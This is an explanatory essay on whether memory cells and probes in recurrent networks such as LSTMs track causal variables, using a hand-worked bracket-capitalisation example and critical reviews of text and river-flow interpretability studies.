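# Do memory activations in recurrent networks track causal variables, and does the tracking carry over to new domains?

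## Recurrent memory and the three claims made about it

A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and passes an internal state, its memory, from each step to the next. The sequence might be the characters of a text, the daily weather over a river basin or the frames of a game. At each step the network receives only the current item, so earlier items can affect the output only through the memory. The memory's contents are not labeled. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions are good, and the memory ends up holding whatever helped the predictions or did them no harm.

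Some of these contents still look readable. Researchers have found an entry in a text model that switches on inside quotation marks, another that decreases over the length of a line and, in a model of river flow, one that rises and falls with the amount of snow in the basin. Such findings can lead to the stronger claim that the network has identified a variable that really matters and relies on it. Several kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse, are needed to establish whether that claim is true and whether it still holds for texts or rivers unlike those in the training data.

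### From one step to the next

In the plainest design the memory is a single vector, the hidden state, written h. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, describe the cycle for a language model. The network turns the current word into a vector, combines it with the previous hidden state to get a new one, and computes from the new hidden state a probability for every possible next word. With x_t for the input at step t and W for a table of weights that stays the same at every step, the update is:

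```
h_t = tanh(W [x_t, h_{t-1}])
```

The function tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Because the network recomputes the whole vector at every step, it has trouble keeping a value intact for long. Training is also difficult because it sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and in a plain recurrent network that signal tends to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

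Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. An LSTM keeps a further vector, the cell state c, and one entry of it is a memory cell. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write the update like this:

```
c_t = f * c_{t-1} + i * g
h_t = o * tanh(c_t)
```

The asterisk means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. From the same information it computes the candidate g, which is the new content available to the cell and lies between −1 and 1. Despite its name, the forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate o sets how much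 of the cell passes into the hidden state. Because the cell adds the new content to the old value, the error signal can travel back along it through many steps, until it reaches a forget gate near 0.

The output layer and the next step's gates receive h, not c, so a cell can store a value in c without affecting either while its output gate is closed. In the networks Karpathy and colleagues trained, some forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, which lets a cell hold a value for many steps, but no cell had an output gate that stayed open or closed throughout.

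*LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) reports that removing the forget gate made LSTMs perform significantly worse on all three datasets, and that removing the input or output gate made them perform worse on speech and handwriting.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler than the LSTM. It has no separate cell state, and a single gate sets how far its hidden state moves towards a candidate state. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) compares the current designs xLSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. These mostly carry a matrix where the LSTM carries a vector, and they are now used in large language models and time-series forecasters. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) groups such designs with the classical networks in one recurrent-memory family.

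### A bracket cell worked by hand

Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is easy to write down weights for a cell that tracks quotation marks. Brackets are just as easy. Suppose a typist copies out text, changing only the letters inside round brackets, which become capitals. A network learns to do the same from the typist's originals and copies. Most of its cells pass the letters along, and one cell determines the case. The output layer prints a capital whenever that cell's hidden value is above 0.4, and the cell then counts as "on".

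The cell needs only a few weights. A gate passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a sigmoid, which maps large positive sums to nearly 1 and large negative sums to nearly 0. Let the forget gate's sum be 10 for an ordinary character and −10 for either bracket, and let the input gate's sum be 10 for an opening bracket and −10 for anything else. Let the candidate be close to 1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and let the output gate stay open. The cell then behaves as follows on the string x(abcde)y, with values rounded.

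| Character | f | i | g | c | h | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x |
| ( | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | ( |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | A |
| b to e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | BCDE |
| ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ) |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y |

The opening bracket clears the cell and writes a 1, letters leave the 1 unchanged, and the closing bracket clears the cell again. An observer would call it an "inside a bracket" cell.

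Suppose every pair of brackets in the training text encloses exactly five characters. Then we could equally well describe the cell as being on when at most five characters have followed the last opening bracket. The closing bracket is always the sixth character, so both descriptions become false at the same point, and no string in the training text distinguishes them.

The other description is a real alternative, because it fits a very similar network. The only change is that the forget gate's sum for an ordinary character is 1.73 instead of 10. The gate is then about 0.85, and the cell loses some 15 percent of its value with every letter. After five letters the hidden value is 0.42, which is still enough for a capital. After six it would be 0.36. On the training text, this leaky cell prints exactly what the holding cell prints. Their outputs differ on x(abcdefgh)y, which has eight characters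 inside the brackets.

| Character | Inside a bracket? | At most five since "("? | h, holding cell | h, leaky cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | yes | yes | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| a | yes | yes | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| b | yes | yes | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| c | yes | yes | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| d | yes | yes | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| e | yes | yes | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| f | yes | no | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| g | yes | no | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| h | yes | no | 0.76 | 0.27 |
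| ) | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The descriptions differ only at f, g and h. The network with the holding cell prints ABCDEFGH, while the one with the leaky cell prints ABCDEfgh.

Looking at the raw values on the training text is a weak safeguard. It would reveal the leak and might raise suspicion, but another cell could count letters and shut the forget gate after five. The case-setting cell would then show a perfectly flat line on every training string and still fail at the sixth letter of a longer bracket.

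### Tracking, and what it leaves open

People who point to such a cell may be making any of three claims: that the cell tracks "inside a bracket", that it has a causal role for that variable, or that both remain true under domain shift, when the data a network is later given differs from the data it learned from. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next.

An activation tracks a variable if its value follows the variable's value over time. When read as on or off, both the holding cell and the leaky cell track two variables without error on the training text: the one their discoverer had in mind and "at most five characters since the opening bracket". So tracking isn't exclusive, because a cell that tracks one variable also tracks every other variable that moves in step with it.

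A cell can also track a variable without affecting the output. Suppose the network had a copy of the holding cell, with the same gate weights but with every weight leading out of it set to zero. The copy would take the same values as the original on every string, so no plot or correlation could tell them apart. Yet overwriting the copy would not change the printed text. The copy and the capitals are correlated because the brackets drive both, though neither affects the other. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) warns that when two things share a common cause, an importance measure based on association can flag a feature that has no effect on the output, and the flag may then be no guide to new cases.

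Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a health survey of 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model, so it could not affect any prediction. A common method for dividing credit among features still gave it credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

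The same gap exists for probes, which are simple models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the disconnect between the probe and the original network as one of the method's main limitations, because the probe's score measures only what the activations contain. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about causal links, since a probe can succeed on activations that don't affect the output. For example, a probe would get a perfect score on the idle copy of the bracket cell.

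### Causal role, and what it leaves open

An activation has a causal role for a variable if changing the activation changes the network's output the way changing the variable should. We can test the holding cell by setting it to 0 just after the network reads b in x(abcde)y. Nothing writes to the cell again before the closing bracket, so it stays at 0 and the network prints x(ABcde)y, leaving cde in lowercase as it should outside a bracket. The idle copy fails this test.

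Two operations of this kind are common. An ablation removes a unit or a direction from the memory, usually by fixing it at zero or at its mean, to measure the effect. An interchange intervention replaces part of the memory in one run with the same part from another run, to test whether the output reflects the new content. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call the input of the altered run the "base" and the input that supplies the new content the "source". They note that "activation patching" in other papers is typically the same operation.

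A causal role is a much stronger finding than tracking, but setting a cell to 0 doesn't show which of two matched variables the cell stands for. The 0 could mean "outside a bracket" or "more than five characters since the opening bracket", and lower case is the right response to both. The leaky cell would therefore pass the same check, because setting it to 0 after b makes c, d and e lower case. An interchange intervention can distinguish the leaky cell from the holding cell, even when both runs come from the training text. It copies the cell's value just after the fifth letter of one short bracket into a run that has just read the b of another. Both positions are inside a bracket, so if the cell stands for "inside a bracket", the next letter should stay a capital. It does with the holding cell, but with the leaky cell it becomes lower case, because the copied value had almost fallen to the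 threshold. A longer bracket immediately reveals the version with a separate letter counter, but this test doesn't, because that version's case-setting cell has the same value at every letter of a short bracket and swapping one value for another changes nothing.

So a cell can play a causal role on the training data and still fail to track the variable in a new domain. On x(abcdefgh)y, the cell with the counter switches off at the sixth letter inside the brackets, just as the leaky cell does. It agrees with "inside a bracket" at nine of twelve characters, and its correlation with that variable falls from 1 to 0.58. An average over a large test set could hide this failure. If the set had ninety-nine short strings for every long one, the cell would still agree with the variable at 99.7 percent of characters, and all the disagreement would be at the last three letters inside the brackets of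 the long strings.

The leaky network fails only at tracking. Its link from cell to output is intact even at the sixth letter, since writing a 1 into the cell after e makes F, G and H come out as capitals. The reverse can also happen. A network could have the holding cell and also a letter counter that blocks capitals after five characters. In training, the counter never affects a letter inside a bracket. On the long string, the holding cell correctly stays on through h, but it has no effect on the output from f onwards. A frozen probe, fitted on the old data and applied unchanged to the new, would still give this cell a perfect score.

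That is good enough for some purposes. Sharkey and colleagues allow that a merely correlated activation may serve if the correlation carries over to the data the probe will be used on, and they want probes tested on data unlike the training data. Even the idle copy of the holding cell would be a perfect bracket detector on strings of any length, although it has no causal role and so could not explain the capitals.

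### Two senses of "causal"

Calling a memory cell's variable "causal" can mean either that the variable affects the network's output or that it is a world cause, a variable that influences the predicted quantity in the process that produced the data. In the typist's office, being inside a bracket is the world cause of capitals because the typist capitalizes whatever is inside brackets. The number of characters since the opening bracket is a proxy, which correlates with the world cause in the training text but may not elsewhere.

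The leaky network does use the proxy. If a bracket is made three letters longer, the network's output changes at the sixth letter, where the typist's never would. Someone could trace the route from the opening bracket through the decaying cell to the printed letter and confirm each link by intervention. Their account would be entirely correct for the network but wrong as an explanation of why texts from this office contain capitals. Experiments on the network can therefore establish that a variable is causal in the first sense without showing whether it is causal in the second.

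Chen and colleagues show that the best way to rank features by importance depends on what the ranking is for. An applicant whom a bank has turned down for a loan wants to know what to change, and only changes to features that the bank's model uses can help. Using records from a lending site, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's features to the average, in order of importance. The predicted risk of default fell far faster when they ranked features by what the model's formula uses than when they spread credit over correlated features. A cancer biologist instead wants to find the genes that affect the response to a drug. To test this case, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a type of model that tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated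 group. Ranking genes by what the model uses recovered fewer of the true genes, since a gene that the model kept could be standing in for a correlated one. Spreading credit over correlated genes doesn't identify causes either, but it leaves more of the right candidates on the list for a laboratory to test.

The senses are easy to confuse partly because a variable in the world can also be a cause of the network's output. Geiger and colleagues draw a single diagram for a network that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, in which food quality shapes the words of the review, the words set the activations, and the activations set the predicted rating. Food quality is then a cause of the prediction. Rewriting the network's memory won't show whether food quality also affected the diner's own rating, because that is a question about diners.

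Even data that researchers design for clarity can contain proxies. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM on an artificial language of nested brackets and digits, up to four levels deep, and found several memory entries that turned on at the fourth level. Each digit in the language equals its nesting depth, so an entry could track depth either by counting brackets or by relying on the most recent digit. The entries also turned on for empty brackets at level four, which is evidence against simple copying of digits, but the network could still infer the depth from a 3 followed by an opening bracket. Strings with wrong digits would distinguish counting brackets from relying on digits, but the language doesn't include such strings.

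A probe can also rely on a proxy for the concept it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a probe to predict a concept from text representations that lacked the concept's feature. When the concept had no correlation with the main task, the probe was about 50 percent accurate, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose as the researchers increased the correlation in the data, because the probe was using the main-task feature in place of the missing one.

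## Single cells read by eye and by correlation

In the best-known early readings of single memory cells, Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They then colored passages by the value of one cell at a time, from red at −1 to blue at +1, and looked for cells whose color followed something a reader would recognize. To their knowledge, nobody had yet demonstrated such cells in networks trained on real data, and ordinary training might have been unable to produce them.

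### Quotation marks, line ends and chords

Several cells matched recognizable features of the text. One started each line at a high value and fell a little with every character until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotation marks, code comments and strings, or the parentheses after an "if". Another grew stronger as code became more deeply indented.

The quote cell is the most striking because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the error signal in training reached back only 100. Training could not directly reward a cell for holding a value longer than that. Karpathy and colleagues hypothesize that such cells develop on shorter patterns and then generalize to longer ones. If nothing rewrites the cell on the way, its forget gate must average about 0.997 for it to keep half its value over 230 steps. At 0.98, it would keep about 1 percent. In that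 passage, then, the cell resembles the holding cell of the bracket example much more than the leaky one.

However, that is a single passage from the same source as the training text, and the networks did not keep track equally well in all cases. On the kernel code, the LSTM predicted closing braces better than a model that uses only the last 20 characters. Its advantage grew with the distance from the opening brace up to about 60 characters, then slowly declined.

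The lines of the *War and Peace* file break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted the breaks distinctly better than the 20-character model did, so it probably carries some record of its position in the line. The line-length cell looks well suited to supplying that record, but the better predictions don't show that it does. Karpathy and colleagues did not change any cell's value to see what happened to the predictions, so their evidence can support claims that a cell tracks a variable, but not that the predictions depend on that cell.

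How these cells were selected also matters. In the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) showed four cells from a model of Wikipedia text, which he picked because they seemed interesting or interpretable, and he noted that many cells weren't. He estimated that about 5 percent were readable, which would be some 77 of the 1,536 cells in a network with three layers of 512, but he gave no rule for deciding which cells count. One of the four turned on inside the double square brackets of a Wikipedia link, but only after the second opening bracket. Another changed steadily across the link, and Karpathy suggested, with a "(perhaps?)", that the network could use this to judge how soon the link should end. He called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the memory spreads much of its content over many cells.

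A person who scans 1,536 cells for recognizable patterns will find some that fit a short passage by chance. LSTMVis, a tool from Strobelt and colleagues, helps check for this by searching the whole dataset. The user marks a few words and sets a threshold, and the tool lists the memory entries that stay above it throughout those words. It then searches for other passages where as many of those entries as possible are above the threshold, and displays the 50 best matches. When the researchers marked "a very marked improvement" in a model of newspaper text, every match was another noun phrase.

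Such a list shows what kind of text goes with the pattern, but not how many noun phrases fail to produce it, because the list includes only matches. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't confirm or deny a hypothesis, and they followed up on this one outside the tool. They computed the on-off pattern for every labeled noun and verb phrase in part of the dataset and plotted the patterns. The two kinds of phrase largely separated.

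That result concerns sets of entries. Single entries with a clear meaning were rare in the text and biological data, except those for quotes, brackets and commas. They were more common in a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one entry might turn on at the start of a familiar progression and stay on until it resolved. Regular data may therefore be part of why some single cells are readable, which is a reason to decode variables from all the cells together. A well-known sentiment unit can also be harder to interpret on unusual inputs. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) reports that the final LSTM state containing this unit is particularly sensitive to the end of the text.

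### Snow in a ten-cell network

Anyone can check whether a character in a text lies inside quotation marks, but a river basin has no such visible labels. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a separate LSTM with ten cells for each of two basins. Each network predicts a day's river discharge from 365 days of precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapor pressure. In the Clearwater River basin, 56 percent of precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing. The much smaller Little River basin has no snow. On about 13 years of test data, the networks scored 0.76 and 0.72 on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

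Hydrologists describe a basin as a set of stores that fill and drain, and a memory cell could in principle fill and drain in the same way. The dataset contained no measurements of the stores, so Kratzert and colleagues used a conventional hydrological model's estimates of the water held in snow, the water in the upper soil, and a lower store that represents groundwater. They called this substitute "far from optimal" but expected its trends to be right. The conventional model calculates snow from much the same weather data that the network receives, so a high correlation between a cell and the snow estimate means that two calculations from similar inputs agree, but neither is a measurement of snow on the ground.

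For each test day, Kratzert and colleagues correlated every cell with every store over a 365-day window, then averaged the correlations over all the windows. Their plot shows only averages with an absolute value above 0.5. In the Clearwater network, several cells correlated highly with snow, although the network had never received snow data. In both networks, several cells correlated highly with both soil stores, and they took this duplication as a sign that the network could be smaller. Because the plot omits weaker correlations, a reader can't tell whether the snow cells correlate with snow much more strongly than the other cells do or only slightly more.

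The cells' correlations with groundwater were markedly higher for the Little River than for the Clearwater, although groundwater feeds about 44 percent of the Little River's flow and 66 percent of the Clearwater's. If cells follow a store because the prediction depends on it, the correlations should be higher for the Clearwater. Kratzert and colleagues wrote that they could not explain the discrepancy.

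### How large a correlation has to be

With 365 independent pairs of values, a correlation of about 0.10 is already significant at the 5 percent level. Daily values of a slow store are far from independent, because today's snow is nearly yesterday's snow. Suppose two series have nothing to do with each other, but each has an autocorrelation of 0.98, meaning that its value on one day correlates at 0.98 with its value the day before. A standard approximation gives the number of independent pairs that would carry the same weight, with a and b as the two autocorrelations:

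```
N_eff = N × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)
      = 365 × (1 − 0.9604) / (1 + 0.9604)
      ≈ 7.4
```

A year of daily data then counts as about seven observations. With only seven, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant, and two unrelated series will have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about a quarter of the time.

Searching across many pairs makes a match by luck more likely. Ten cells and three stores give 30 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would pass 0.75 by luck would be 79 percent. Keeping that chance at 5 percent requires a much higher threshold, as the last row shows.

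| One year of daily values | Correlation needed at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|
| Independent from day to day | 0.10 |
| Autocorrelation of 0.98 in both series | 0.75 |
| The same, with a search over 30 pairs | 0.94 |

The last figure is somewhat too strict, because the cells share their inputs and the soil stores tend to move together, so there are fewer than 30 separate chances of a high correlation. More importantly, Kratzert and colleagues averaged the correlations over many years. Their one-year windows overlap heavily, but 13 years still contain 13 separate windows. For unrelated series with no season in common, the correlation in a single year is typically within about 0.4 of zero, and the average over 13 years within about 0.1. Day-to-day persistence alone would therefore almost never produce an average above 0.5, even in the best of 30 pairs.

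A shared yearly cycle could easily produce a high correlation, and averaging doesn't remove the cycle, because it returns at the same time every year. Two smooth yearly waves that peak d days apart have a correlation of cos(2πd/365) over a full year, which is 0.87 for a gap of 30 days and 0.51 for a gap of 60. If the peaks were randomly timed, two thirds of pairs would have a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. Almost everything in a river basin varies with the seasons, so a cell can correlate with snow simply because both are seasonal.

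A cell could correlate with snow simply because it tracks temperature. NeuralHydrology's *CustomLSTM*, a tutorial for a software library of river models, plots the cells of a 20-cell network trained on one basin and points out that one follows temperature quite closely. Temperature is among the network's inputs, so the cell may do little more than pass it along. Suppose a cell with a forget gate of 0.98 keeps a running average of temperature and rises as the average falls. The averaging delays the cell by about 40 days. If the coldest day comes in mid-January and the snow peaks at the end of March, the cell peaks about 35 days before the snow. If both are modeled as annual sine waves, their correlation is 0.83. But the cell holds no information about precipitation, so it would have the same value after a dry winter as after a snowy one with the same temperatures.

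A shared seasonal cycle might also explain the puzzling groundwater result, if the Little River's groundwater follows the wet and dry seasons more closely than the Clearwater's does. Repeating the comparison with the yearly cycle removed would test this.

### From the weather into the cell

Kratzert and colleagues made one further check that bears directly on the temperature explanation. They took cell 4 of the Clearwater network, which had the highest correlation with snow, and asked how the weather inputs had produced its value. The method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input and moves in small steps to the actual input. At each step it measures how sensitive a chosen quantity F is to each input. The share of F credited to input i is:

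```
credit_i = (x_i − x'_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i on the way from x' to x
```

Here x is the actual weather, x' is the baseline, and F is the value of cell 4 on the last day. They used 1,000 steps and a sequence of zeros as the baseline, which in their scaled data represents a year in which every day has average weather.

Precipitation had the largest positive influence on the cell and solar radiation had a negative influence, as we would expect if the cell tracked snow, which builds up from snowfall and melts in the sun. The inputs mattered only when temperatures were around or below freezing. In October 1999 the temperature dropped, the influences appeared and the cell began to rise, and it fell again as the weather warmed. Precipitation would have no influence on a running average of temperature, so the check is evidence against that explanation for this cell. However, it covered only one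 time window for one cell, and that cell came from the top of the ranking.

This evidence strengthens the claim that cell 4 tracks snow. It can't show that the discharge prediction uses cell 4, because the formula covers only how the weather affects the cell. An idle copy of cell 4, like the idle copy of the bracket cell, would receive the same credits for precipitation and sunlight without affecting any prediction.

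In this network, the missing link from cell 4 to the predicted discharge would be easy to examine. The prediction is a weighted sum of the ten hidden values on the last day, plus a constant. Cell 4's direct contribution is therefore its hidden value times a single weight, which anyone with the trained network can read off. A weight near zero would rule out a sizable direct contribution, though the cell could still affect the prediction indirectly by influencing the gates of other cells on earlier days.

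Kratzert and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to the discharge to count how many days of past weather affected each prediction. For the Clearwater, the count was below about 20 days in late summer and reached 140 to 150 days in the melting season, which includes the start of winter. The melting-season prediction therefore depends on winter weather, as does cell 4, but winter weather could affect the prediction through other cells. The count can also be high without snow. In the snowless Little River basin, the median rose to about 120 days in the wet season.

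### Cells on a test bench

The readings so far depend on a person having a variable in mind. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* by borrowing a method from engineering. They took single cells out of trained LSTMs and fed each one two artificial signals, a sudden step and a sine wave. They measured how far the cell's output moved in response to the step and how long it took to settle. For the sine wave, they measured the output's amplitude and frequency, and how well it kept time with the input.

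They then removed cells one at a time from 128-cell networks to see whether strong responders mattered more. Removing a cell with a strong response tended to do more damage in a network that forecast carbon dioxide levels and in another that classified handwritten digits. In a network for protein structure, the error stayed about the same whichever cell they removed. When they varied the network size, the average amplitude fell roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Each cell does less in a larger network, so a single cell is less likely to carry a variable alone.

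These measurements describe how a cell behaves, such as whether it is fast or slow, but not what it tracks in real data. They are also taken with the cell isolated from the others, which can change its behavior. In the bracket network with the separate letter counter, for example, the case-setting cell would be cut off from the counter and hold its value indefinitely, like a genuine "inside a bracket" cell.

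### Better readings at little cost

Inspection is a good way to find hypotheses. Probably no one would plan a test for a cell that activates only at the second square bracket before having seen one. Inspection becomes a problem when researchers also use the passage or year that suggested an interpretation as evidence for it, which they can avoid with existing methods.

With text, researchers can write their interpretation of a cell as a rule, such as "above 0.5 inside quotation marks and below it elsewhere", and score it at every character of new text. They should count errors inside and outside quotations separately, because a cell that never switches off makes no errors inside them. The new text should include very long quotations, quotations that run across line breaks, and quotations that are never closed, because rival interpretations differ in these cases.

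For rivers, the most useful control is probably to correlate the cell's values from one year with the snow of another. If the result is nearly as high as for matching years, the cell mostly tracks the time of year. A related test compares the cell and the snow on one fixed date, say 1 April, across the 13 test years. The season is then the same in every pair, and successive values are a year apart, so they are much closer to independent. A cell chosen in advance would need a correlation of about 0.55 to be significant. Researchers can make that choice by picking the best cell on some of the years and reporting its correlation on the others.

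The cell should also match snow better than simple baselines do. A running average of temperature and the total precipitation on freezing days are two such baselines, and both can be computed from the inputs alone. A third is an untrained LSTM with random weights, since its cells also blend recent weather and will vary with the seasons. If the best of ten untrained cells matches snow almost as well as cell 4 does, little of the correlation comes from what the network learned about rivers.

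## Decoding variables from the whole memory state

A search through single cells can miss a variable that the memory holds. Training doesn't push an LSTM to store a variable such as snow in one cell, because the gates and the output layer use weighted sums of all the hidden values. Suppose one cell holds the amount of snow in a basin plus a seasonal wave, and a second cell holds the wave alone. If snow and wave are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the first cell correlates with snow at 0.71 and the second at 0, but subtracting the second from the first gives exactly the snow. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, expect dropout to spread information further. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network does better if it doesn't depend on any one part.

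A linear probe looks for such combinations. For a memory of 64 cells it is a weighted sum:

```
ŝ = b + β_1 c_1 + β_2 c_2 + ... + β_64 c_64
```

The researcher runs the trained network, records the cell values at every step, and picks the constant b and the weights β that bring ŝ closest to the known values s of the variable. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. The researcher should score the probe on data not used in the fitting. In the two-cell example, the fitted weights would be 1 and −1. The second cell gets a weight of the same size as the first even though it doesn't track snow, so a probe's weights are a poor guide to which cells track the variable.

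A probe is also far more likely than a single cell to fit a variable by chance. By the estimate used above for slow daily series, a ten-year record of a store contains only about 75 independent values, and 64 freely chosen weights could match much of that record by chance.

### Two ways to do a sum

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers, to choose between two accounts of how the same network works. They trained GRUs with 15 hidden values to compute bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. Plots of one network's hidden values gave only hints. Two of the values jumped whenever the next number had to be subtracted, but the output layer gave one of them hardly any weight.

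Such a sum can be solved in one pass in at least two ways. A recursive solver works out each bracket separately and stores the earlier results until it needs them. A cumulative solver keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. After the 3 in the example, the recursive solver should hold −1, which is 2 − 3, and the cumulative solver should hold 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3. Hupkes and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any in training, the correlation between the probe's output and the correct value was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive values.

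This is much better evidence than a score of 0.95 alone, because both variables come from the same symbols and the probes had the same form. It isn't conclusive, since a network could store the recursive values in a form that no weighted sum recovers. The running total also fitted poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right. The GRUs made larger errors on those expressions too, which is weak evidence that the decoded total is related to their answers.

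### One probe for 669 catchments

Lees and colleagues applied the method to rivers, training a single LSTM to predict discharge in 669 catchments across Great Britain. Its inputs were a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that would evaporate if supply were unlimited), along with 21 fixed attributes such as soil type and land cover. It never received soil moisture or snow depth. They then fitted one probe per target to the 64 cell values, using the same weights for every catchment because they expected the network to represent soil moisture the same way everywhere. Sharing the weights also makes a chance fit much less likely, although catchments under the same weather are not independent.

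The probe was an elastic net, a regression that adds two penalties to the squared error. With n for the number of samples, the fit minimizes

```
(1/2n) Σ (ŝ − s)²  +  αρ Σ |β_j|  +  (α(1 − ρ)/2) Σ β_j²
```

The first penalty sets the weights of uninformative cells to exactly zero, and the second spreads weight across cells whose activations are correlated. Lees and colleagues used α = 1 and ρ = 0.15.

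The targets came from ERA5-Land, a land surface simulation that runs on reconstructed weather and does not directly use soil moisture measurements. As with the snow estimates for the ten-cell network, a good match therefore means that two calculations from similar weather agree. For four soil layers, from the surface down to 289 cm, the median correlations over all catchments were 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77. A separate probe for snow, fitted to the 33 catchments where more than 5 percent of precipitation falls as snow, had a median correlation of 0.84.

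The paper states that a correlation of 0.84 means the probe accounts for 84 percent of the variance in snow. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is about 71 percent. For the soil layers, the squares are 72, 81, 79 and 59 percent, and only the 81 percent figure supports the abstract's "R2>0.8".

These soil scores are "for the training period", according to their table's caption, so they don't come from held-out data. Lees and colleagues also chose the penalties for the best performance on the training sample, which is odd because a penalty can only increase the squared error on the data used for fitting. It is unclear whether the snow score comes from held-out data, because 1998–2008 is the test period in the text but belongs to the training dataset in the snow plot's caption. A probe with 64 shared weights probably doesn't overfit hundreds of catchments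 by much, but the LSTM's own weights may also fit the training years better than others, which would raise the probe's scores. Lees and colleagues also didn't hold out any catchments, and they leave probing in unseen basins to future work.

When they fitted a snow probe to all 669 catchments, every weight came out as zero. The penalty explains this result, which therefore does not show that the memory lacks information about snow. With these settings, every weight is zero unless some cell's covariance with the rescaled target exceeds 0.15. Because snow matters in only 33 catchments, the covariances can easily stay below that limit. A failed probe is weak evidence that the memory lacks a variable unless the researcher has also tried smaller penalties.

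The probe clearly failed to recover the average wetness of catchments with unusually wet or dry soils. It followed the ups and downs but put them around the national average, an offset that doesn't affect the correlation within a catchment. Lees and colleagues then tried a non-linear probe, a small neural network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. It had similar correlations and much smaller offsets, and they concluded that the memory does contain the catchment's average wetness. However, the LSTM receives the catchment's fixed attributes, so its memory may instead contain information that identifies the catchment, and a probe with about 1,500 weights could learn to match each catchment to its average.

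### Shared weather and local soil

Lees and colleagues ran two controls on the soil probes, refitting the probe each time. One paired each catchment's memory with the soil moisture of a different catchment, and the other shifted the data by 180 days. The appendix for these controls lists slightly different scores for the correct pairing than the main table does.

| Soil depth | Main table | Appendix, correct pairing | Another catchment's soil | Shifted by 180 days |
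|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

They take the declines as evidence that the decoded signal is specific to the catchment and the time. Some of it is, but most of the score remains when the soil moisture comes from the wrong catchment. The correlation falls by only 0.14 to 0.16. In the top layer, the variance explained falls from 77 to 52 percent, so having the right catchment accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in soil moisture. The other layers give nearly the same result. This happens because British soils get wet and dry out together, and some neighboring catchments share a grid square in ERA5-Land.

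A simple model gives a rough estimate of how well the probe tracks local conditions. It assumes that soil moisture is a national signal plus a local one, that the probe's output mixes the two in the same proportions, and that the national parts match perfectly. The probe's score against another catchment's soil moisture is then the national share of the variance, which is 0.72 for the top layer. Its score against the right catchment's soil moisture is 0.72 + 0.28q, where q is the correlation between the local parts. That score is 0.88, so q is 0.57 for the top layer, and it ranges from 0.50 to 0.58 across the four layers. In the same model, a single national curve with no local information would correlate with each catchment's top layer at √0.72, or 0.85, which is as high as the figure in the main table. Researchers could measure local tracking directly by subtracting the national average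 from every catchment's soil moisture and probing for what remains.

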